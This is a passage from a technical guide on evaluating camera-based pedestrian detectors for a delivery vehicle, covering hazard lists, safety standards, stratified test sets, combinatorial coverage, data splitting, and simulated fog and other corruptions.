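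Neither list covers problems that occur together in much detail. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to list these combinations in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They start from an existing list of factors that degrade car cameras and divide them into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Experts then give each factor two or three states. A scratch on the lens, for example, may be insignificant, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection.

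The "use" group has six factors. Four of them (a misplaced sensor, an impact, contaminants and the vehicle's dynamic settings) have two states, and the other two (obstructions and scratches) have three. This makes 2⁴ × 3² = 144 combinations, and removing those that the experts consider infeasible leaves a grid of 108 situations. They run from the first, where nothing is wrong with the camera, to the last, where all six factors are in their worst state.

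Each row then becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in a given row. A team can see which rows have no requirement or no test. For row 108, a sensible requirement would be that the vehicle detects the damage and stops, because expecting normal detection would be unrealistic.

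Shahbeigi and colleagues propose the framework but have not tried it on a working detector. The 108 rows cover only one of the five groups of factors. The grids for the other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24 rows, and crossing all five would produce about 81 million situations. If a team keeps the grids separate, it won't consider a scratched lens in poor light, because scratches and light belong to different groups. The factors do not include fog or rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which situations to test first to future work.

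### Putting the conditions in order

Some ranking of hazards is unavoidable. The 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs, and *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that trying to cover the whole checklist leads to a combinatorial explosion. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) found that 954 of the 1,470 rows in the full published list described safety-related changes to an image, and then used eight image transformations.

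Engineers commonly rank failures by how often they occur, how much harm they do, and how likely someone or something is to detect them in time. Many score each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply, although a score of 8 need not mean twice as much as a score of 4. Estimates in ordinary units are easier to check. The delivery company might make these guesses for every 10,000 pedestrians its vehicle meets during a winter in the harbour town:

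| Condition | Pedestrians met | Extra misses | Chance the vehicle recognises the problem and slows down | Extra misses at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet night | 2,000 | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Low sun | 400 | 160 | 75% | 40 |
| Mud on the lens cover | 300 | 150 | 20% | 120 |
| Fog | 200 | 60 | 90% | 6 |

Low sun causes slightly more misses than mud, but the vehicle usually recognises glare and rarely recognises mud, so mud moves up to second place. Fog comes last with 6, but that figure assumes that the fog warning works 90% of the time, as listed in the fourth column. If the warning worked only half the time, the figure would be 30, not far below low sun's 40, so the company should test the warning before relying on it. The order can change again if the company gives more weight to misses that could cause more harm. For example, if the sun is lowest at half past eight, when the vehicle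 passes a school, the company might count each miss in low sun ten times, which would put low sun first with 400.

Weather records can replace some of the guesses, provided they come from the right place and time. A weather station ten kilometres inland may miss most of the sea fog, and fog at 4 a.m. doesn't matter if the vehicle starts at 7. Maintenance logs show how often staff found mud on a lens, but not how long the vehicle had driven with it. Incident reports reveal false alarms better than misses. A vehicle that brakes for a shadow annoys the people behind it, while a pedestrian who steps out of the way may never know that the detector missed her. The people who run the vehicles can fill some of these gaps. They may know that the depot's pressure washer leaves drops on the camera every morning, or which street faces straight into the sunrise.

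The same people should take part in the analysis itself. Chambers (2025), in a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, outlines a HAZOP worksheet for a similar vehicle. It is a small self-driving flatbed that carries parts around a factory and uses cameras and a laser scanner to avoid people.

### What the lists miss

Two conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration and software, and add a fifth category for combinations. They say earlier work covers combinations only marginally. One of their examples is a cracked lens that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation both scatter light. They illustrate the categories with altered recordings but do not measure how much the combinations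 reduce a detector's performance.

An expert who lists conditions by following the path of light also can't reliably predict what a network has learned. If a detector relies on pale paving, it may miss a woman on dark cobbles, even in a sharp picture that looks fine to the expert. Images from cities reserved for testing can expose this weakness.

Software can search for some of the missing cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts of obstacles, runs them in a simulator and records any that make the navigation software break a safety limit. Its scenarios are arrangements of objects, such as clutter or a narrow passage, so it would not find a case like mud on a lens. Zendel accepts that no test set can fully match the open world, and the original CV-HAZOP team intended to keep adding to the checklist as systems failed in tests and in use.

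### What the standards require

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 requires this search. It covers systems that cause danger even though nothing in them has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses people in fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software errors. Possenti and colleagues place environmental problems under ISO 21448 and hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, with combinations often involving both.

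Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. To reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, known or unknown, a manufacturer has to identify the system's weaknesses and the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. If the delivery vehicle's detector is weak at low contrast, a wet night is a triggering condition. The standard's text, as quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), refers to conditions known from "external information or lessons learnt", which gives incident reports and maintenance logs a formal role. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system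 in use.

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving safety requirements for these components from, among other things, a definition of the possible inputs, a safety analysis, and weaknesses discovered in operation. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the document for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The delivery company would still have to work out whether missing 10% of pedestrians is tolerable, given the vehicle's speed, brakes and other sensors.

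Once the company has a target, it can check whether the detector meets it under each condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for a detector that uses a laser scanner. For each triggering condition, the data may show that the detector meets the target, show that it doesn't, or be insufficient to decide. The result depends partly on how many independent examples the testers have collected. If the detector fails, its supplier can choose a different confidence threshold for that condition, but the vehicle then needs a signal indicating when the condition applies. The manufacturer can also improve another part of the system or narrow the operational design domain, which could mean that the delivery vehicle makes no rounds after dark in the rain.

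## Building a test set from operational data

Once the delivery company knows which conditions matter, it has to collect images of them. The order of the steps matters because later steps often can't repair earlier mistakes. The company defines where and when the vehicle will operate, records there with the vehicle's own camera, and notes the conditions of each recording. It then draws a sample, separates test recordings from training recordings, has people mark the pedestrians, and freezes the finished set. The company refreshes the set as the vehicle's work changes.

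### What to record

The company defines the population first because this determines what the final miss rate will describe. It might choose every pedestrian who comes within 30 metres of a vehicle on its delivery routes, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., over a whole year. Recordings from June alone can't represent that population, however many there are.

Existing images are cheaper than new recordings, but they tend to make a detector look better than it is. People who put photographs on the web have usually pointed the camera at a chosen subject, held it steady and deleted the failures. They also photograph unusual things more than ordinary ones. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) mentions "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes where there are none because its training data contained too many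 giraffes. A picture taken with a phone at eye level also looks different from one taken 60 centimetres above the road through a plastic cover.

Demonstrations mislead because the staff wash the lens beforehand and know where to walk, and good-weather trials leave out the days that matter most. Even the vehicle's own recordings can be a poor sample if the company saves storage by keeping only the video around events such as hard braking. A pedestrian whom the detector misses entirely causes no braking, so video of the worst errors would not be kept. Saving a few seconds of video at random times avoids this.

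The test recordings should come from the same camera model that the vehicles in service use, mounted at the same height and angle and behind the same cover. The company should keep the images as the detector receives them, after the camera's software has adjusted the brightness and compressed the file. Otherwise it can't tell whether the weather or the change of camera caused a poor result.

Each recording then needs labels for its conditions, such as the place, time, vehicle, light, weather and state of the lens. Instruments can supply some of these. For example, a visibility sensor measures how far one can see through fog, and photographs of the lens cover before and after each round show when mud arrived. The people who add the remaining labels shouldn't know whether the detector found the pedestrian. Otherwise they may label a hazy image "fog" when the detector failed and "clear" when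 it succeeded, which would exaggerate the effect of fog on the detector. The guidebook also recommends a data card for every dataset, a short document that lists the dataset's source, purpose, date, processing and known limitations.

### How many images of fog?

Suppose the company has improved its detector, and each image shows one pedestrian. The vehicle meets clear weather in 80% of images, rain in 12%, fog in 3% and a dirty lens in 5%. The detector misses 4% of pedestrians in clear weather, 8% in rain, 30% in fog and 20% through a dirty lens. The overall miss rate is

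0.80 × 4% + 0.12 × 8% + 0.03 × 30% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.06%.

A manager who sees only the overall miss rate of 6% can't know that the vehicle misses almost a third of pedestrians in fog. The next update could double the fog rate to 60% without the manager noticing. If it also cut the clear-weather rate from 4% to 2.8%, the overall rate would fall slightly, to 6.0%.

Reporting each condition separately solves this only if the test set has enough images of each. A random sample of 1,000 images contains about 30 in fog. For a miss rate p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 30% and n = 30, that is 16 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 14% to 46%. With 300 fog images, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. But a random sample would need 10,000 images to include that many, and people would have to mark the pedestrians in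 all of them.

It is cheaper to sort the recordings by condition and draw a chosen number from each group, or stratum. The table compares random and stratified samples of 2,000 images each, with margins in percentage points.

| Condition | Miss rate | Images, random | Margin | Images, stratified | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4% | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| Rain | 8% | 240 | 3.4 | 300 | 3.1 |
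| Fog | 30% | 60 | 11.6 | 300 | 5.2 |
| Dirty lens | 20% | 100 | 7.8 | 300 | 4.5 |
| Overall | 6.06% | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

The stratified sample measures the miss rate in fog more than twice as precisely, with almost no loss of precision in other conditions. Its raw miss rate is 10.9% because difficult images are far more common in the sample than in use. The company corrects for this by multiplying each stratum's miss rate by that condition's share of use and adding the results, which again gives 6.06%. It can also weight each image by its condition's share of use divided by its share of the sample. Fog makes up 3% of use and 15% of the sample, so each fog image gets a weight of 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, while each clear image gets 0.80/0.55 = 1.45.

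Too much oversampling makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. With 300 images from each of the four conditions, the overall margin of error would be 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 for a random sample of 1,200 images, because clear weather still dominates the overall rate but now has too few images.

The weights have to come from recordings that nobody selected for their difficulty. If fog makes up 6% of those images and clear weather 77%, the overall miss rate is 6.8% instead of 6.06%, though the miss rate in fog stays at 30%. The company can also change the weights to estimate the miss rate in a foggier town without collecting new data, provided the fog there is about as dense. If the number of pedestrians per image varies between conditions, the weights should be shares of pedestrians, not of images.

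All these margins assume independent images, which neighbouring video frames are far from being. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of video contain 300 images of fog, and the same man in a dark coat may appear in all of them. If the detector misses him in the first frame, it will probably miss him in the next. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 300 fog images come from 10 drives with 30 frames each, and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 300 images are then equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and the margin is back at 16 points. If the company took three frames from each of 100 drives instead, the images would be equivalent to about 188 independent ones, for a margin of 6.6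 points.

### Combinations of conditions

A test set stratified by single conditions can still miss combinations of them. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of the angle of the car, the rain and the direction of the sun.

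Software testers handle such cases with combinatorial testing, which requires only that every combination of some small number t of conditions appear at least once. A small t is used because studies of ordinary software suggest that interactions among six or fewer inputs are enough to trigger most failures, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023). The t-way coverage of a dataset is the fraction of possible t-way combinations that it contains.

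Suppose the company records light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and lens (clean or dirty), and its images are of these kinds:

| Training images | Test images |
|---|---|
| Day, dry, clean lens | Day, dry, clean lens |
| Day, rain, clean lens | Night, rain, clean lens |
| Night, dry, clean lens | Night, dry, dirty lens |
| Day, dry, dirty lens | Day, rain, dirty lens |

Three conditions with two values each make 12 possible pairs of values, such as "night and rain". The test images contain all 12, so their two-way coverage is 100%. The training images contain nine, or 75%, and lack night with rain, night with a dirty lens, and rain with a dirty lens. The test set's three-way coverage is lower, because it contains only four of the eight possible triples and lacks night with rain and a dirty lens.

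Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a related measure for comparing two datasets. Here, the company counts the pairs that occur in the test set but not in the training set, and divides by the total number of pairs in the test set, which gives 3/12, or 25%. The detector has to handle those three pairs without having trained on them. Missing combinations in the training data can also cause a model to learn the wrong feature. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training images lacked combinations such as a husky in snow.

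In their aerial images of aircraft in California, the northern images contained 98% of the pairs of conditions found in the southern ones, but the southern images contained only 88% of the pairs found in the northern ones. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, while one trained on the northern images did just as well in the south. Coverage correctly predicted which model would do worse in the other region, but with only two regions, a random guess had an even chance of being right.

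Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in more detail in a paper of the same title. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and the group of similar images that a second network placed it in. At a rotation of 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in training, and 18% on the rest. But coverage was unrelated to error when they left out the second network's grouping, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or loops. A company that records the wrong conditions could therefore have complete coverage and learn little from it.

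In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) describe a method for finding which conditions affect a model by leaving one combination of conditions out of training at a time. They train a new model without that combination, keep the training set size and everything else the same, and compare results on test images with and without it. In satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's largest sideways viewing angle affected neither. The method takes a lot of computation because each combination requires a new training run, but it can shorten the list of conditions that people have to label afterwards.

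Coverage also doesn't measure how often a combination appears, so a single image of a wet night counts as much as a thousand. In a pilot study with simpler kinds of machine learning, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that an uneven mix of combinations in training could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. For testing, the company should use coverage to find empty cells and the margin of error to decide how many images each cell needs.

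A test set that covers every pair of settings can still miss many failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways, such as blur or noise, and the question's text in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Two models from the Qwen family failed at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions for which they had passed all 40 single-change tests, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. Sets of 25 combinations designed to cover all pairs of settings found only 53–57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and starting with combinations that had often made other models fail found about 80%.

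These percentages are for typing errors, so they don't transfer to fog and mud. But the result suggests that a company with a limited budget should cover all the pairs it considers plausible, then spend what remains on severe combinations and on those that earlier versions of the detector failed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives a similar measure as an example of how to judge whether a test is adequate. The measure identifies which combinations of features a dataset contains or lacks, compared with the environment where the system will operate.

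### Splitting the recordings

Suppose a woman with a pram is in view for four seconds, or 120 frames. If the company randomly assigns 80% of frames to training and 20% to testing, about 96 go into the training set and 24 into the test set. The test then measures how well the detector recognises a woman who appears in about 96 of its training frames. This problem, called leakage, also affected the lens-dirt images in WoodScape, a public driving dataset.

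The solution is to keep related images on the same side of the split. How large these groups must be depends on the claim the company wants to make. To claim that the detector works on new days along familiar routes, the company has to hold out whole days. To claim that it works in new towns, the company has to hold out several whole towns, because each town counts as only one observation. A claim about new vehicles requires holding out all the images from some vehicles, since each camera sits at a slightly different angle and has its own scratches. Mud may stay on a lens for days until somebody washes it, so a split by day could put the same smear in both sets. The company should therefore keep all the recordings between two washes together.

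Developers can also rotate which groups they hold out during development. Brown and colleagues recommend this for predicting the score on the real test set.

Holding out two things leaves less data for training than holding out one. Suppose five vehicles have each recorded the same number of images in each of five towns, and the company reserves one vehicle and one town. Only 64% of the images come from a training vehicle in a training town. Another 4% come from the reserved vehicle in the reserved town, and the remaining 32% are new in one respect. Training on that 32% would expose the model to the reserved vehicle or town, but those images are useful for testing. Half come from the reserved vehicle in familiar towns and half from familiar vehicles in the reserved town, so the company can estimate the harm from each change separately. It couldn't do this if only one vehicle had ever visited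 the reserved town.

Grouping is also more likely than a random split to remove whole conditions from training. If most of the fog came on two days and both go to the test set, the detector will train on almost no fog. Lanus and colleagues list keeping all frames from one flight together as one of the ways of dividing data that can make a model less useful. The company should therefore calculate the coverage of the training and test sets after each split and, if necessary, move whole days between them. It has to do this before anyone sees a score.

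### Marking pedestrians and keeping the set secret

Marking pedestrians is slow, so it makes sense to mark only the images selected by sampling. Fog hides pedestrians from annotators as well as from the detector. If 100 people are present in a set of fog images, annotators might mark only 80 of them. If the detector finds 56 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the true one is 44%. Annotators can reduce this error by following each person through the video until they are close enough to see clearly, or by using a second sensor such as a thermal camera. Volunteers standing at known positions would eliminate the error, though they wouldn't behave like ordinary pedestrians.

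If software draws the first bounding boxes to save time, it shouldn't be the detector under test, because tired annotators will tend to leave out objects it missed. Blurred or overexposed images should stay in the test set, even though people sometimes remove them from training data, because the vehicle will have to work with such images in operation.

Freezing the set means fixing the list of images, the labels, the weights, the scoring program and the required result before the first test. A checksum, a short code calculated from the files, will reveal any later change.

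After that, the developers shouldn't see the images. Brown and colleagues write that once developers have received a test set, even just to report their own score, evaluators should not use it for future tests. To avoid this problem, they describe several options. The evaluator can supply a new set for each round, send the developers unlabelled images and score the answers that come back, or require the developers to hand over the model, which the evaluator then runs without sharing anything. The third option protects the images best. With the second, developers could still look at the images and adjust the detector to suit them.

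Brown and colleagues also suggest asking the developers to predict the score in advance. If the detector does much worse than they predicted, it may have overfitted the training data, or the test set may include conditions that were missing from the developers' own images. The separate score for each stratum can help the company tell which.

Keeping test images secret conflicts with the developers' need to learn from failures. If the evaluator shows them the 90 pedestrians that the detector missed in 300 fog images, they can fix the faults, but those images are no longer a fair test. Replacing them may take another winter. The company can prepare by collecting three batches of fog images, each from different days, and using one at a time. Once developers have seen a batch, they can train on it, and the evaluator tests with the next one. The evaluator should also limit and record test attempts,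 because developers can overfit to a batch even if they see only the scores.

A small company without an independent test department could give the images to an outside laboratory, or to an employee who doesn't work on the detector and whose pay doesn't depend on the score.

The set also needs refreshing when the company changes the camera, adds a town or discovers a new kind of failure. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the evaluator should run the old detector on it as well. If the old detector missed 6% on the old set and the new detector misses 8% on the new set, the company can't tell from those figures alone whether the update made the detector worse. If the old detector misses 9% on the new set, the update probably helped.

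### Two sets with separate scores

The US defence department has written more about these steps than most organisations. Its 2025 guidebook gives advice for developmental tests, and its manual, which took effect in December 2024, sets requirements for operational tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract and key performance targets, while operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it in the planned environment.

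The Department of Defense manual distinguishes a test set that developers and testers share from an independent test set that developers never receive. The independent set must represent operational conditions. It should account for familiar data, include new, out-of-distribution examples, and grow more comprehensive over time. The programme manager must establish a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data. The testing organisations must withhold the data and reserve it for independent tests.

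The manual also says that the independent set must share no instance with the other sets. This rule is too weak for video because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different instances. A test set could follow the rule and still have extensive leakage, so an evaluator needs to apply it to whole drives or days.

The Department of Defense guidebook says that developers commonly set aside 10–30% of their data for testing, and that part of this can go to outside testers as independent sets. It recommends that testers check whether the parts are statistically similar and large enough. It also says the data should represent how often situations occur and how often they occur together, which a list of single conditions can't show. It says the testing community is expected to insist on deciding for itself whether data for independent tests are fit for their purpose.

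Requiring the parts of a dataset to be statistically similar seems to rule out reserving a test set from an unfamiliar town. The 2024 framework from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) contains a similar tension. It says that splits should generally be representative, but it also calls for emphasis on regions that the data cover thinly. A single set with a single unweighted score can't do both. For example, if fog makes up 3% of operational images, a test set that raises its share to 15% is no longer representative.

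In 2021, Brown and colleagues had already suggested solving this problem by using different test sets for different purposes. The first set covers the important conditions and reflects how likely each one is. Other sets contain data from shifted sources, such as a new sensor. The further these data are from the training data, the lower the required score may be.

The delivery company's first test set is the stratified sample of 2,000 images. It can include extra foggy images and still give a representative score, because the company knows how common fog is and can reweight the results. The second set comes from reserved towns. The company doesn't know how much of its future business will be in towns like those, so it can't choose a correct weight for this set and has to report the score separately.

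Suppose the detector misses 6% of pedestrians in the first set, after reweighting, and 20% of 500 pedestrians in the reserved towns. If the company combined the two by treating the first set as 2,000 ordinary images with a 6% miss rate, it would report a miss rate of about 9%. Adding another 500 images from the reserved towns would raise that figure to about 11%, even though the detector and the streets were the same.

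## Experiments with simulated weather and lighting

Collecting 300 images of real fog could take the delivery company most of a winter, but software can add fog to 300 clear images in minutes. The labels from the clear images stay valid because the pedestrians haven't moved, and those labels include people whom annotators would overlook in real fog. The company can also thicken the fog in steps while the street, the camera and the people stay the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for ships. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, they give low cost, reusable labels and a range of severities as reasons for altering images instead of collecting them.

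Testing the detector on the same people in clear weather and in fog also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose it misses 10% of 1,000 independent pedestrians in clear weather and 18% of 1,000 different ones in fog. The 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is 3.0 points. If the same 1,000 people appear with and without fog, and the fog causes 80 new misses and no new detections, the margin is 1.7 points.

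All of this depends on the added fog looking like fog to the detector.

### How to draw fog

Water droplets in fog scatter some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera out of its path. In uniform fog, each metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share left after d metres is exp(−βd), where β measures the fog's density. The droplets also scatter daylight from elsewhere towards the camera. This extra light, called airlight, makes fog look white instead of black. Where the fog is deep enough to hide everything behind it, the camera records only airlight, with brightness A.

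Let I be the brightness of the beam as it travels. Over a short distance Δx it loses βIΔx to scattering and gains βAΔx of airlight. (The gain has this size because a beam that already has brightness A stays the same.) The beam therefore changes at the rate β(A − I), and the gap between it and the airlight shrinks exponentially. For an object of brightness J at distance d, the camera records

I = J exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

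Each pixel is a mixture of scene and airlight, and the contrast between two objects at the same distance d falls to exp(−βd) of its original value. Visibility V is commonly defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so β = ln 50 / V, or 3.912/V. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre, and 14% of the contrast remains at 50 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a wall. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat is 40, the wall is 120 and the airlight is 200. In clear air, the coat and the wall differ by 80. In this fog, they are 92 and 146 at 10 metres, a difference of 54. At 50 metres they are 177 and 189, so the coat is almost indistinguishable from the wall.

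The software therefore needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A second camera, a laser scanner or a network that estimates depth can supply it, but errors in the distances produce patches of haze that are too thick or too thin. A simpler method is to lay the same grey over the whole picture. When visibility is 100 metres, real fog leaves 82% of the contrast at 5 metres and 2% at 100 metres. A flat overlay that leaves 38% everywhere is right only for objects 25 metres away. It hides closer objects too much and more distant ones too little, so even if the total number of misses is right, the test may be wrong about which people the detector would miss in real fog.

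A test that simulates fog with a physical formula can still omit the densities that matter. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) lists the fog densities in Foggy Cityscapes as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 780, 390 and 200 metres. The delivery vehicle has to work at 50 metres, so Foggy Cityscapes would not test its hardest conditions.

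The formula also assumes uniform fog and daylight. At night the airlight comes from street lamps and headlights, so A varies across the image, and each lamp has a halo that the formula can't produce.

### Rain, snow, darkness and glare

Falling rain has no equally simple formula. Wang and colleagues draw it as a layer of thin, slightly blurred rectangles, and make it more severe by adding more streaks and making them longer and brighter. The layer doesn't make the road look wet or add puddles, reflections, spray or open umbrellas. Drawn snow has the same weakness, since the ground stays bare unless the software repaints it. Drops and dirt on the lens need a different kind of model, because they bend or block light close to the camera.

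To simulate sun glare, Wang and colleagues place a bright spot on the upper edge of the box around a ship. They build the spot from concentric circles that get brighter towards the centre and add four thin spikes. Because the glare is placed where it is likely to do harm, the result reflects unfavourable conditions rather than an average sunny day.

Software that merely darkens a daytime photograph imitates low light poorly because it leaves out the added noise. Light arrives in separate photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average has random variation of about √N. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. A detector may therefore have less trouble with a darkened photograph than with one taken in low light. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors of that period on photographs darkened to a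 fifth of their brightness. Mean average precision fell by only 3 to 5 points. Brightening the photographs threefold lowered it by 9 to 14 points, probably in part because brightening turns pale areas pure white and permanently destroys detail. On real photographs taken in poor light, the same detectors scored 14 to 32 points lower than on the original set, though those photographs also showed different scenes.

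### ImageNet-C and its successors

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) was an early comparison of networks with people. The researchers trained a separate copy of one network on each of several distortions, such as noise or low contrast. Each copy beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but training on one distortion generally did not help with others. Adding uniform noise as a second training distortion did not solve the problem. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses the data, which include about 83,000 human responses across twelve families of distortion, to compare the mistakes of people and networks.

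For a tester, the finding means that a developer who trains on the exact fog effect in the test can get an excellent score that reveals little about snow, or about fog drawn in another way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore asked researchers not to train on the effects in their new benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, at five severities each:

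- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The fog is a random cloud pattern, different for each photograph, and takes no account of distance.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

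CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error (CE) over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Suppose a network's error rates at the five fog levels are 30, 36, 42, 52 and 65%, which add up to 225, and AlexNet's add up to 330. The network's CE for fog is 225/330, or 68%. Suppose also that the network gets 24% of clean photographs wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong. Over the five levels, fog adds 225 − 5 × 24 = 105 percentage points to the network's errors and 330 − 5 × 44 = 110 to AlexNet's. The ratio of these increases, the relative corruption error, is 95%. The network makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog almost entirely because it makes fewer on clean photographs.

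Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet shrank on corrupted images. Its error on clean photographs was 55% of AlexNet's, but its mean corruption error (mCE), which averages its error relative to AlexNet's across types of corruption, was 76.7%. The values ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. They concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

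Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to object detection. They averaged the detection score over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, then divided it by the score on clean images. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, kept 50% of its score on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. It kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, but part of that advantage may come from the scoring rule, under which looser bounding boxes count as correct.

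Percentages like these can also make a detector seem more robust when it has only become more accurate overall. On COCO, the standard Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 points, keeping 50% of its score. A version with a much larger network for analysing the image also lost about 18 points, falling from 41.3 to 23.4, but it kept 57% because it started higher.

Michaelis and colleagues improved detectors across corruptions, severities and datasets by adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings. This probably helped because the copies scramble surface texture, which fog and noise also disturb, and so push the network to rely on shapes.

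### Raising the haze until detection fails

Benchmarks with five fixed levels leave gaps between them. A sweep uses many closely spaced levels instead, and RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, show how to run one with the Natural Robustness Toolkit. Their example is a detector for drones:

1. Run the detector on a clear aerial photograph and store its output, here 5 people, 15 cars, a motorcycle and 2 trucks.
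2. Apply haze of strength zero and check that the score against the stored output is exactly 1. A lower score would mean a fault in the test itself.
3. Apply 30 strengths of haze from 0 to 2.7, run the detector on each altered image and compute its mean average precision.
4. Plot the score against the strength, with separate curves for small and medium-sized objects.

The score fell almost linearly as the strength increased, reaching zero at about 2.5, and it fell sooner for small objects. RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest that operating at strengths above 1.5 would require countermeasures or further training. They stress that a real evaluation needs more than one photograph.

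The sweep also needs labels drawn by people. It compares the detector's output with what the same detector found on the clear photograph, so it ignores any person the detector missed there and counts a falsely reported car as correct for as long as the detector repeats the mistake. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say the detector kept finding objects near the bottom of the picture because a depth map puts the thickest fog at the horizon, but their code never passes the map to the haze function, which then treats the scene as flat. The detector may instead have kept finding those objects because they were closer to the drone and so looked larger.

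In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) applied seven effects to 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams, in steps of 2.5% of maximum strength. They recorded each image's first-failure coefficient, the lowest strength at which the detector's output changes. Averaged over images and effects, the coefficient was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% and 43.0% for two members of the faster YOLO family, and 39.6% for a detector from the Detectron2 software library.

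Failure here also means a change from the detector's own output on the clear image, and only the object it recognised best counts. A detector could miss every pedestrian in the fog and still pass if the object it recognised best was a parked van that it continued to detect. The coefficient is therefore a useful measure of how stable the output is, but it can't give a miss rate.

Faster R-CNN's result under brightening also looks odd. It didn't fail on any image at any strength, while the other three detectors failed at average strengths of 17 to 25%. A perfect score with no variation is a reason to check the scoring software. Without brightening, Faster R-CNN still leads, with 67% against 47% for the better YOLO model.

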